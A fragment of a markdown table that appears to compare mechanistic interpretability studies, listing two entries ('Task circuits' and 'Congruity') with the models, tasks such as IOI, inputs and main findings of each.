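| Task circuits (Li and Subramani) | Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3, OLMo-2 | 4B | Six, including IOI and addition | Tasks, corrupted prompts | Whole components across prompts and tasks |
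| Congruity (Sun and Toneva) | Networks with known programs, GPT-2, Pythia | 2.8B | Permutations, IOI, parts of speech | Tasks, prompts, similarity measure | A shared IOI interpretation within each model family |
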